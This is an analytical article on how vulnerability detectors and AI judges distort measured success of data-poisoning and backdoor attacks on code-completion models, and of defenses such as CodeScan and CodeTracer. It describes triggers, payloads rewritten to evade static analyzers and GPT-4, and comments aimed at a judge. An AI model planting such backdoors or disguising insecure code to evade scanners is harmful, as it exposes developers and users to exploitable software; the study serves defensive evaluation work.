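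A detector can correctly flag a weakness that causes little or no harm. One of the example functions in *Poison with Style* redirects a visitor to another web address after checking only that the address contains "example.com". This check is weak because an attacker can put that text anywhere in a malicious address. The program that the language model built from this function keeps the weak check but has no redirect, and it returns a budget forecast with fixed numbers whatever the address. A query that looks only for the weak check would flag this program, although an attacker who got past the check would gain nothing.

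The results on unrelated code raise a similar doubt. Tran and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on 1,000 randomly chosen real scripts. For the model trained to write cross-site scripting, CodeQL found the flaw in 83.2% of cases with the trigger and 0.6% without it. Most Python scripts do not serve web pages, so the model was presumably adding web code to programs that didn't need it. Such code may never run. The researchers used prompts without the trigger to test whether the models still write working code, so those tests don't show how often the vulnerable completions did what the developer needed.

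The trigger works, even though it is unclear how much of the flagged code is dangerous. On real scripts suited to improper input validation (CWE-20), CodeQL flagged 90.9% of completions with the trigger and 5.8% without it. The trigger only changes how code is formatted, which should not affect CodeQL's results, so the model must have learned to respond to it.

Tran and colleagues also ran a held-out detector, a tool that they had not used to build the attack. This was CodeShield, a code scanner from Meta, which they applied to the vulnerable code from a smaller poisoned model:

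| Weakness | Flagged by CodeShield, with the trigger | Flagged by CodeShield, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers take the zeros as evidence that the attack is stealthy, but the rates are almost the same without the trigger, which suggests they depend on the type of weakness. CodeShield may have no suitable rules for the other three, or CodeQL may have raised false alarms. A second tool is more informative if it is known to detect the weakness in its ordinary form. Sun and colleagues took a related precaution by adding a benchmark that uses both CodeQL and the analyzer SonarQube, so their conclusions would not depend on a single tool.

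### A search with a different judge

A detector can also shape an attack by guiding the attacker's search. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) describes INSEC, an attack in which a malicious editor plug-in adds a short comment to every prompt without changing the model. To find an effective comment, the attacker's program randomly changes a pool of candidates, has the model write 16 completions per task with each one, and keeps those with the highest estimated vulnerability rates.

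The judge influences this search much as the labels influence the attack in *Poison with Style*. If a comment leads the model to write harmless code that the judge mistakes for vulnerable code, the search will keep that comment.

Jenko and colleagues used different detectors for the search and the final score, mainly because CodeQL was too slow to run thousands of times. They guided the search with simple handwritten rules, then scored the results on new tasks using CodeQL queries for each specific weakness. The average vulnerability rate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 22% to 73%. If the search had mainly exploited mistakes in the simple rules, CodeQL would probably not have found such a large increase. An error common to both detectors could still have gone unnoticed, since both check for the same known flaws.

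To check for such errors, the researchers reviewed 50 results by hand and found that CodeQL's precision was 98%. A badly inflated score is therefore unlikely, although precision under attack could differ somewhat because the sample mixed completions from attacked and unattacked models. The researchers did not report CodeQL's sensitivity. If CodeQL missed many flaws, the true rates are higher than the reported ones.

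### 154 insecure completions, or none

For CodeBreaker, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite payloads so that they kept their behavior but detectors no longer reported them. To compare CodeBreaker with older attacks, they counted the completions that contained a working payload, then subtracted those that static analyzers or GPT-4 would detect.

For the plain attack, with a comment as the trigger and one round of training, the researchers' results table lists "154 → 0". Of the model's 400 completions, 154 were insecure, but the researchers give the "actual" number as 0 because detectors catch all 154. The success rate is therefore 38.5% if success means "insecure" and 0% if it means "insecure and undetected".

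The next table adds up the counts from all three rounds of training, with 1,200 completions per attack:

| Attack | Insecure | Insecure and undetected, as the study counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | 470 (39.2%) | 0 |
| Payload hidden in docstrings | 86 (7.2%) | 0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 96 (8.0%) | 0 |
| CodeBreaker, version against static analyzers | 439 (36.6%) | 439 (36.6%) |
| CodeBreaker, version against the GPT-4 API | 467 (38.9%) | 467 (38.9%) |
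| CodeBreaker, version against ChatGPT | 314 (26.2%) | 314 (26.2%) |

The plain attack produced slightly more insecure code than any version of CodeBreaker, so CodeBreaker's only advantage is avoiding detection, which is what the researchers designed it to do. But someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the plain attack had failed to poison the model.

The last column also oversimplifies, because it counts either all of an attack's insecure completions as undetected or none of them. When the researchers ran GPT-4 ten times on a Jinja payload disguised to evade it, GPT-4 missed the flaw eight times. If it missed flaws in the completions at the same rate, a single scan would catch about 37 of the 185 that the study counts as undetected after one round of training.

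The version disguised only against static analyzers gets another advantage. Yan and colleagues count all 439 of its completions, while the older attacks lose every completion that either a static analyzer or a GPT model catches. Yet they write that payloads with only this disguise do not get past GPT models, which is why they developed the heavier one. A defender who used both kinds of detector would presumably catch some of the 439. How many is hard to estimate, because GPT-4 found few such Jinja samples in the 2026 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, while newer models found more.

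### How independent was the held-out test?

Yan and colleagues tested whether payloads disguised to evade one set of analyzers also evade others. GPT-4 rewrote a payload repeatedly, and Semgrep, Bandit and the commercial tool Snyk Code checked each version, until ten candidates had evaded all three. The researchers ran this search five times for each of 15 weaknesses, which gave 50 candidates per weakness. They then tested the candidates on two analyzers that had not guided the search, CodeQL and the commercial tool SonarCloud.

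| Analyzer | Role | Candidates that evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, Bandit, Snyk Code | Guided the search | 100%, by design |
| SonarCloud | Held out | 94% to 100%, depending on the weakness |
| CodeQL | Held out | 62% to 100%, depending on the weakness |

On average, about 94% of candidates evaded CodeQL, and for eight of the 15 weaknesses all of them did. The evasion rate was lowest for programs that connect to a remote computer without verifying its identity, where CodeQL caught 19 of the 50 candidates that the guiding analyzers had missed. Testing only with the guiding analyzers would have hidden this difference, because the search continued until those analyzers reported nothing.

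CodeQL's results also influenced the design of the search. Before the main test, the researchers tried four versions of their instructions to GPT-4 on the Jinja payload, and the shares of candidates that evaded CodeQL were 26%, 54%, 92% and 96%. They kept the 92% version, which changed the code less than the 96% version. The Jinja result in the main test is also 92%. In another experiment, which also included candidates caught by the analyzers guiding the search, 61.8% of the Jinja candidates evaded CodeQL.

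For the poisoning, Yan and colleagues used only payloads that had evaded all five analyzers. CodeQL and SonarCloud would therefore find nothing in the final set, even if they had caught most of the candidates. Because this selection used both tools, neither is still held out, and an independent test of the final payloads would require a sixth analyzer.

A real attacker could select payloads the same way, since anyone can run these tools. If the defender relies on one of the five, the evasion is genuine. But the researchers assume the attacker does not know which tool the defender uses. If the defender uses a different tool, the 62% to 100% range is better evidence than the final set, although it covers only two tools.

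A more independent test used two language models that had not guided the search. The researchers showed them 30 payloads disguised against GPT-4, of which Meta's Llama-3 missed 29 and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25. These results would be easier to interpret alongside the same models' results on the undisguised payloads, because any disguise would seem to work on a model that misses the plain version too.

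### Warnings about the wrong flaw

Whether a payload has evaded a detector also depends on which warnings count. Yan and colleagues mainly checked whether the rule that had flagged the original payload still flagged the rewritten one. A rewritten payload could pass this test and still set off a different rule.

They therefore ran a wider check on 30 randomly selected vulnerabilities. The static analyzers, run with their full sets of security rules, gave no new warnings. GPT-4 reported no vulnerability in 25 of the 30 rewritten samples. In two others, it reported only flaws other than the target, and the researchers counted these as evasions too. In the last three, it warned about operations that the rewriting had introduced. So the evasion rate against GPT-4 is 90% if only warnings about those introduced operations count as detection, and 83% if any warning does.

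The study prints a reply from GPT-4 to the Jinja payload that was disguised to evade it. GPT-4 warns of path traversal, which is the wrong flaw, so the payload counted as undetected under the study's rules. For the plain payload, however, a wrong answer had apparently counted as a detection.

Counting a detection only when GPT-4 names the right flaw makes sense as a test of code understanding. It fits less well with the researchers' argument that defenders could simply discard any completion a scan flags. A defender who did this automatically would also discard the disguised payload, whatever reason GPT-4 gave for flagging it. The best argument for not counting warnings that name the wrong flaw is that GPT-4 also raises them for harmless code, so developers might start to ignore them.

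### Insecurity and detection as two numbers

The argument for counting only undetected flaws assumes a careful defender. Yan and colleagues assume that the defender can scan both the training files and the model's completions. Hiding a payload in a docstring gets it past the first scan because static analyzers generally ignore docstrings. But the poisoned model then writes the payload as ordinary code, which the second scan can catch. Against this defender, the older attacks do no harm even if they produce hundreds of insecure completions.

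Many developers are not this careful. Jenko and colleagues point out that static analysis is less common in practice than one might expect, that the tools are often misconfigured by their users, and that insecure code from GitHub Copilot has already appeared in public repositories. In Yan and colleagues' user study, nine of ten developers accepted at least one planted flaw without changing it. The tenth made small changes but left the flaws in. For people who don't scan their code, the plain attack's 154 insecure completions matter as much as CodeBreaker's.

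The choice of rule can change which attack looks stronger. The next table shows results for three attacks under two rules, with CodeQL as the only detector. The table assumes that CodeQL catches every plain payload and no disguised one, as Yan and colleagues' counts imply. The studies used different models and prompts, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Attack | Success means CodeQL flags the completion | Success means the completion is insecure and CodeQL does not flag it |
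|---|---|---|
| Plain attack on the Jinja call | 38.5% | 0% |
| CodeBreaker, version against static analyzers | About 0% | 44.5% |
| *Poison with Style*, CWE-20 | 94.9% | None of the successes it counted |

In *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it. CodeBreaker would look like a failed attack under that rule, because its researchers chose payloads that CodeQL misses. CodeBreaker's rule would exclude all the successes in *Poison with Style*, because CodeQL flagged every one of them.

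Reporting insecurity and detection separately avoids this problem. Let $I$ be the share of completions that are insecure, and let $D$ be the share of those insecure completions that a particular detector catches. Then

$$\text{share insecure and undetected} = I \times (1 - D).$$

For the plain attack, $I$ is 38.5% and $D$ is 100%. For CodeBreaker's version against the five static analyzers, $I$ is 44.5% and $D$ is 0%. A better detector would raise $D$ without changing $I$.

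The detector that the attacker tried to evade can measure $D$, but $I$ has to be measured by a different method. Yan and colleagues' check for a working payload can measure $I$ because it doesn't depend on any of the five analyzers. Exploit tests would be stronger, since they don't depend on how the code is written.

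## How does the choice of judge change what a defense appears to achieve?

Suppose a coding assistant runs CodeQL on every completion and blocks whatever it flags. If researchers then score the remaining completions with the same CodeQL queries, the attack success rate will be zero for any model and any attack, because the filter has already blocked every completion that would count as a success.

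The hypothetical oracle from the first section caught 30 of 40 vulnerable completions. If a study used it both to filter completions and to judge the ones that remained, ten vulnerable completions would get through and the study would report none. If the study instead used a detector that caught only 5 of the 40 for both roles, 35 would get through and it would still report none.

*Poison with Style* shows how much the result depends on the pairing of filter and judge. Tran and colleagues scored their attack with CodeQL, so a CodeQL filter would have cut every success rate to zero. A CodeShield filter would have left three of the four success rates unchanged, because CodeShield flagged none of the code in those cases. Measuring how well either filter protects users would take a third judge, because the CodeQL filter's zero is automatic and the code CodeShield missed may include some of CodeQL's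 false alarms.

### Cleaning the training data

A defender can also scan the training files and discard the ones that CodeQL flags. If CodeQL then scores the trained model's completions, it may still find vulnerable ones, because the model can learn the payload from files that the filter missed. Whether CodeQL detects those completions depends on how the attacker hid the payload. The table assumes that CodeQL recognizes the plain payload.

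| Form of the payload in the training files | Does the filter remove the files? | Does CodeQL flag the resulting completions? | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | Yes | Few are left to flag | Low, correctly |
| Plain code inside docstrings | No | Yes, because the model writes it as live code | High, correctly |
| Disguised code | No | No | Low, wrongly |

Gao and colleagues tested CodeQL as a filter on poisoned files for the Flask example. It missed every file from the docstring attack and every file disguised to evade GPT-4. The attack disguised to evade GPT-4 succeeded on 65% of prompts, where success meant that the model wrote the attacker's code. If CodeQL had also scored those completions, it would probably have flagged almost none of them, and the attack would have appeared to fail even without the filter.

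CodeQL also missed 53% of the files from the plain attack, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues caught every such file with a single Semgrep rule. The poisoned files may explain part of the gap. One example from Gao and colleagues calls `render()` with no arguments, so a pattern rule would flag it but a flow query would not.

The perfect Semgrep result applies to one known payload, for which a rule already existed. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep on a harder case. The training set had 1,200 pairs of an English description and a Python snippet. Improta replaced some of the safe snippets with vulnerable ones, covering many types of weakness, and added no trigger. Semgrep then scanned the set with a broad collection of security rules.

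| Share poisoned | Poisoned snippets found | Poisoned snippets missed | Safe snippets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None to find | None to miss | 91 of 1,200 |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 of 1,140 |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 of 1,080 |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 of 960 |

Semgrep's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.40 at 5% poisoning to 0.70 at 20%, but its sensitivity hardly changed, from 58% to 62%. F1 rose mainly because there were more poisoned snippets to find and fewer safe ones to flag by mistake.

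A filter that deletes the snippets Semgrep flags also removes some of the safe examples that could teach the model the secure version. False alarms dropped by 53 when vulnerable snippets replaced 240 safe ones. If the rest of the set stayed the same, Semgrep had flagged about 22% of those 240 safe snippets, compared with 4% of the other 960. The 240 were secure solutions to the tasks that the attack targeted.

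Improta also tested two methods that look for unusual patterns inside the trained model. Spectral signatures score each training example by how far its internal representation lies along the main directions of variation. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups according to which neurons they activate. Their best F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.40, both with 20% of the data poisoned. With 5% poisoned, spectral signatures worked best on one model, where they found about 17 of the 60 poisoned snippets and wrongly flagged about 100 safe ones. One version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the snippets in a clean set.

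These figures measure how well each method finds poisoned data, not how much it weakens the attack. Removing 35 of 60 poisoned snippets might not cut the success rate by more than half. Gao and colleagues planted only 20 poisoned files among 80,000 for most attacks, and success rates reached 89%. But Improta's 60 snippets covered many weaknesses, so the 25 that Semgrep missed might have less effect. To find out, someone would have to train a model on the filtered data and score it with a different judge, because Semgrep might overlook the same flaws again.

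### Training against a detector

Developers can also use a detector to change how a model writes code, for example by retraining the model with a reward for every completion that the detector doesn't flag. In the greeting function, the model could earn the reward by calling `render_template()`, which is safe. If the detector only had the short pattern rule for the Jinja call, the model would get the same reward for joining strings, which is as vulnerable as that call, or for writing an empty function.

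PromSec does something similar without retraining. Dai and colleagues describe it as repeatedly rewriting the prompt until a tool such as Bandit finds nothing, so a clean report from that tool is not evidence that the method works.

Adding a second detector, as Sun and colleagues did with SonarQube, helps if it covers different flaws. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that CodeQL missed some weaknesses in Go programs and added a script that uses regular expressions to detect path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialization (loading data in a way that can run an attacker's code). Such a script covers the gaps that researchers have noticed, but a retrained model may write the flaw in a form that neither tool recognizes.

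### Scanning the model for a recurring payload

CodeScan, the tool for which Yan and colleagues compared language models as judges, examines a model after training. The defender names a weakness and supplies 20 ordinary prompts for which a clean model should write safe code. The scan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to write the rest of the payload once it has written the first token, even without the trigger. CodeScan therefore adds each token in a vocabulary, one at a time, to the end of all 20 prompts and lets the model continue.

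If the token is `with`, a model poisoned with the Flask payload will often open a template file and render it directly. The file and variable names will differ, so CodeScan replaces names and values with placeholders and groups the completions line by line according to the remaining structure. If the largest group has more than five completions and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan follows that group to the next line. Otherwise it calculates how evenly the completions are spread over the $K$ groups:

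$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of completions in group $i$. $H$ is largest, at $\log_2 K$, when all groups are the same size. If $H$ is above 85% of that maximum, the shared code ends at the previous line. If not, CodeScan follows the two largest groups. With groups of 8, 6, 3 and 3, $H$ is 1.87 and the limit is 1.70, so the shared code ends. With groups of 9, 8, 2 and 1, $H$ is 1.60, so the scan continues with the groups of 9 and 8.

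Clean models also repeat themselves. For example, they tend to list the months of the year after the token `month`. CodeScan therefore has GPT-5 mini check whether the recurring code contains the named weakness, and reports the model as poisoned only if it does.

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, 90 poisoned and 27 clean. CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98, which covers only the 84 smaller poisoned models. It flagged all 84 and recovered the right payload from 81. It also succeeded on the six larger poisoned models. The table compares CodeScan with GPT-5 mini alone and with BAIT, an older scanner that looks for repeated tokens instead of repeated structure.

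| Method | Right payload recovered, of 84 poisoned models | Clean models flagged, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 (7.41%) |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 77 | 3 (11.11%) |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini as a final check | 18 | 0 |
| BAIT | Not comparable | 19 (70.37%) |

CodeScan and GPT-5 mini alone differ by only one false positive, which is too little to show that comparing structures prevents false alarms. The clearer benefit is speed, since CodeScan took 58 minutes on average and GPT-5 mini alone took 176. Adding the judge to BAIT eliminated all 19 false alarms but did not help it find payloads.

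CodeScan uses GPT-5 mini to judge code, but the evaluation checked CodeScan's results independently. The researchers knew which models were poisoned because they had poisoned them, and human experts checked whether the recovered code contained the planted weakness. When GPT-5 mini misjudged a piece of code, the mistake therefore counted against CodeScan.

The results apply to weaknesses that the defender names in advance. A model poisoned to write code vulnerable to SQL injection could pass a scan for cross-site scripting. The main tests covered three such weaknesses, and a smaller test added path traversal and unsafe deserialization. The models called "clean" are just ones that nobody poisoned, and even they often wrote code that binds to all network interfaces.

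The test against payloads disguised by GPT-5 was much smaller, with one new attack on one model. Because the payload could evade GPT-5 mini, the researchers had no adequate automatic judge. They gave CodeScan the payload's first token, inspected the output by hand, and found the vulnerable pattern, which shows that the structural comparison still worked. In normal use, however, GPT-5 mini judges the recovered code and might miss the vulnerability.

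### Tracing a reported completion

CodeTracer, by Gao and colleagues (July 2026), starts after the attack has worked. Someone reports a prompt and the malicious completion that followed it. GPT-4.1 describes the unsafe behavior and picks out the relevant snippet $c$. A second model converts this snippet and every function in the training files into vectors, so that similar code gets similar vectors. Each file $d$, with functions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, gets the score of its closest function:

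$$\text{score}(d) = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \operatorname{sim}(c, d_i).$$

GPT-4.1 then reads the 500 highest-scoring files and decides whether each contains the same unsafe behavior.

Across eight attacks and three payloads, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it identified reduced the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% of prompts to at most 3%. CodeTracer still worked fairly well when attackers padded the poisoned functions with unrelated code (5% missed) or added comments telling the judge not to analyze those functions (2% missed).

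The defense also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. Most attacks used only 20 poisoned files, so most of the files it removed were clean. Losing 72 of 80,000 files does little harm. Some of the removed clean files may also contain the flaw, since "clean" here means only that the researchers did not plant it.

All of this depends on someone first reporting a malicious completion. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, and they simulated the reports by having the poisoned models generate 100 malicious completions. They knew the payload, so nobody had to notice it. In practice, whoever makes the report must judge whether the completion is vulnerable. Developers may not notice the vulnerability, as in the CodeBreaker user study. A company could use CodeQL to make the reports, but it would probably miss the disguised payloads.

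The 3% therefore applies only after someone has recognized the attack, which continues at full strength until then. An attacker could also send false reports to get good training files deleted, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review reports.

### Lower scores from code that is no better

A defense can reduce the measured success rate without giving developers more safe, working code. Suppose a poisoned model writes 100 versions of the greeting function, and the judge is the short pattern rule for the direct Jinja call. With invented numbers:

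| | Direct Jinja call | Joined strings | Broken code | Safe call | Rate by the pattern rule | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| The defense works | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| The flaw takes another form | 5 | 35 | 0 | 60 | 5% | 40% |
| The code breaks | 5 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 5% | 5% |

The pattern rule gives all three defended models the same score. An exploit test would catch the joined strings, because the script tag would come back unescaped. Where exploit tests are impractical, researchers can use a held-out detector that covers other forms of the weakness, or have people review a random sample of the completions that the first judge passed. Reviewing only the flagged completions would miss a flaw that has changed form.

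To expose broken code, researchers have to run functional tests on the same completions that they score for security. Dai and colleagues propose a measure called SAFE, which gives partial credit for code that nearly works. A completion that passes a share $p$ of its tests scores

$$\text{secure} \times \frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1},$$

where "secure" is 1 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Safe code that passes every test scores 1, safe code that passes half of them scores 0.38, and an empty function that passes none scores 0. The "secure" part still comes from a scanner, so SAFE does not reveal flaws that the scanner misses.

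A defense may also remove only the payload that the defender knows about. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues planted files from four attacks and had CodeTracer trace a completion caused by one of them. They count it as a success if CodeTracer identifies only that attack's files. This is good attribution, but a provider who deleted only those files would leave the other three attacks in place. The published false-positive rate of 0.00 does not show whether CodeTracer identified only those files, because flagging all 60 of the other attacks' files would also round to 0.00. In a related case, Yan and colleagues trained three forms of the Flask payload into one model, and CodeScan found only two of them.

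A test that uses only the reported trigger and counts only the reported payload would miss any other backdoor behavior that survives the defense. Researchers who planted the triggers can try all of them, count the weakness in any form, and compare the result with that of a model trained on the same clean files without the poison. A company that does not know the other triggers can still test ordinary prompts for a range of weaknesses, but this may miss a well-hidden backdoor.

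Even a real drop in the payload rate may have a cause other than the defense. Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean code and then fine-tunes the model on clean files. After they removed 4% of the neurons and fine-tuned for ten rounds, the plain path traversal attack's success rate at ten completions per prompt fell by 25 percentage points, to 55%. But in their undefended model, the rate had fallen by 27.5 points between the second and tenth rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, with the poisoned files still in the data. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on the same clean files without removing any neurons would show how much the pruning contributed.

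## How far can an imperfect judge distort a success rate?

The invented oracle from the first section reported 36 vulnerable completions out of 100 when there were actually 40. The error was small because its ten missed flaws and six false alarms partly cancelled each other out. With other error rates, a successful attack can look like a failure.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let $p$ be the true share of vulnerable completions, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the vulnerable completions and wrongly flags a share $1-Sp$ of the safe ones, so the observed rate is, on average,

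$$q = Se\cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

$q$ equals $1-Sp$ if none of the completions are vulnerable and $Se$ if all of them are. A judge with 20% sensitivity and 95% specificity will therefore flag between 5% and 20% of completions on average, whatever the model writes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% overstates true rates below 33% and understates those above it, so it can make a weak attack look more successful than it is and a strong attack look less successful.

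Solving the equation for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It applies to any judge that gives yes-or-no labels, but it fails when $Se + Sp = 1$, because the judge then flags safe and vulnerable code equally often and $q$ contains no information about $p$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes a judge that does better than guessing, so $Se + Sp$ must be above 1. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result, which can fall below 0% or above 100%.

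### A disguised attack and a defended one

Suppose a plain attack makes 40% of completions vulnerable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A second attack also makes 40% vulnerable but disguises its payload, which cuts the judge's sensitivity to 20%. In a third case, a defense cuts the plain attack's true rate to 10% without affecting the judge. The last column shows the rate corrected with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the original sensitivity of 90%.

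| | True rate | Sensitivity | Observed rate | Corrected with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | 40% | 90% | 39% | 40% |
| Disguised attack | 40% | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| Plain attack with the defense | 10% | 90% | 13.5% | 10% |

The undefended disguised attack produces four times as much vulnerable code as the defended plain one, but its observed success rate is lower. Correcting with the old sensitivity makes the comparison worse, because it lowers the disguised attack's rate from 11% to 7%. The right sensitivity, 20%, gives a corrected rate of 40%.

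Even then, the corrected rate is imprecise. Suppose the study scores 400 completions and estimates the judge's error rates from 100 vulnerable and 100 safe completions that people have labeled. The standard formula for the uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues use with small adjustments, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 47% for the plain attack and about 6% to 74% for the disguised attack. The second interval is wider because the correction divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies the sampling error more. This divisor is 0.85 for the plain attack and only 0.15 for the disguised attack.

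### Why error rates do not carry over

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) derives the error that results from correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another. If the real sensitivity and specificity differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta Se$ and $\Delta Sp$, the corrected rate is wrong by

$$\frac{p\,\Delta Se - (1-p)\,\Delta Sp}{Se_{\text{borrowed}} + Sp_{\text{borrowed}} - 1}.$$

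For the disguised attack, this is $0.4 \times (-0.7) / 0.85$, or about −33 percentage points, which is the gap between 40% and 7%.

Fiedler also found a real case in which the correction increased the error. A language model judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

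A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make equal success rates look different. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that attacks break 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates can still be 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, but detects 90% and miscounts 30% on the second.

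A judge's error rate can change even when the content it judges stays much the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and found that changing the style of the answers raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On undisguised harmful requests, one judge was 45% accurate on one model's answers and 58% on another's. Those figures are low partly because the researchers labeled only answers that a different judge had flagged, which left out most of the easy cases.

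The form of the vulnerable code varies across the conditions of a poisoning study, and the judge's error rates can vary with it. Each attack has its own payload, which the judge may detect more or less often. When the prompt contains the trigger, most of the flaws may be disguised payloads, which a scanner recognizes less easily than the ordinary mistakes the model makes without the trigger. A defense can also remove the recognizable flaws and leave the others, which lowers the judge's sensitivity on the flaws that remain. Specificity can change too, for example if the defense makes the model write more broken code that the judge mistakes for vulnerable code. A study therefore needs separate error rates for each attack, for prompts with and without the trigger, and for the model before and after the defense.

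*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not restore the successes the judge missed, so it suits a judge whose main fault is false alarms. For the disguised attack above, 8 of every 11 flagged completions are vulnerable, so the correction would lower the rate from 11% to 8%, further from the true 40%.

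### What attack@k does to false alarms

Attack@k needs only one flagged completion per prompt, so each extra sample is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe completions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ samples is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

At $f = 2\%$, a model that never wrote a vulnerable line would have an attack@10 of about 18% and an attack@50 of about 64%. Keeping its attack@50 below 5% would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

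Missed flaws have much less effect on attack@k. Suppose 20 of a prompt's 50 completions contain the disguised payload, and the judge has a 20% chance of catching each one. It then has a 99% chance of catching at least one. A judge that misses four out of five vulnerable completions could therefore still give a nearly correct attack@50. However, even a low rate of false alarms per completion could badly inflate it.

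In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because completions for the same prompt resemble each other and share the code above them. If an analyzer misreads something in that code, it may flag all 50 completions. In the extreme case, all the false alarms come from one prompt in 50, on which the judge is always wrong. The false alarm rate is still 2%, but attack@50 is inflated by only 2 points. The rate per completion is therefore not enough to work out how much attack@k is inflated.

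The path traversal results for the unpoisoned model in the study by Aghakhani and colleagues show this kind of clustering. The share of prompts with at least one flaw was 2.5% with one completion per prompt, 12.5% with ten and still 12.5% with 50. If each completion had an independent 2.5% chance of containing the flaw, the share with 50 completions would have been about 72%. That estimate is rough because the 2.5% comes from a single prompt out of 40, but the share did not rise between ten and 50 completions. Some or all of the flaws counted may be real, but false alarms could cluster in the same way.

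*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged completions for each prompt instead of stopping at the first. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of completions, independently of one another, requiring four flagged completions out of 50 would cut the share of falsely counted prompts from 64% to about 2%. This threshold would not help if the judge makes the same mistake on all 50, and it would also exclude prompts for which the model writes the payload only once or twice.

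For a fair comparison, the unpoisoned model needs as many samples as the poisoned one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a test that sends harmful requests to a chatbot, without using any attack. With 50 tries per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The original study had reported 31% with one try, though with a different judge. Comparing an attack's best result out of 50 with that 31% would credit the attack with successes that repeated sampling can produce alone.

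### Reporting the best of three temperatures

Aghakhani and colleagues describe reporting a code model's best result across three temperatures as standard practice, but the highest of three noisy results tends to overestimate the true rate. Suppose the true attack@k is 40% at every temperature and the study uses 40 prompts. If the three results vary independently, the highest will average about 47%. The real overestimate is probably smaller, because the three results come from the same prompts and so share some of their noise.

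This practice can also select for the judge's mistakes. A high temperature makes the output more varied and sometimes garbled. If the judge wrongly flags more of that code, the highest success rate may come from the temperature where the judge is least reliable. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the temperature on a separate set of prompts, or by publishing all three results.

### The same prompts with and without the trigger

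In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested whether a trigger makes a model write insecure code more often. Like TrojanPuzzle, their attack never shows the whole payload in the training files, but it doesn't need the hidden word to appear in the trigger. The main trigger was a line about a software license. For most weaknesses, they took 120 prompts, made versions of each with and without the trigger, and sampled ten completions per version.

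Results with and without the trigger were compared using McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. The test counts only the prompts whose result changed. If the trigger has no effect, changes in each direction should be about equally common. If 20 prompts become insecure when the trigger is added and five become secure, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance (the p-value) is below 0.01.

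Since each prompt has ten completions, the researchers had to decide how many must be insecure for the prompt to count as insecure. In one version, a single insecure completion is enough. The stricter version requires at least two when the trigger is absent and at least seven when it is present. The researchers chose these thresholds to make it hard for the attack to pass.

| Attack and model size | Prompts with at least one insecure completion, without and with the trigger | p-value | Insecure completions, without and with the trigger | p-value, stricter test |
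|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, 350 million parameters | 22%, then 86% | Below 0.01 | 7%, then 64% | Below 0.01 |
| Unsafe deserialization, 2 billion | 15%, then 38% | Below 0.01 | 3%, then 14% | 0.39 |
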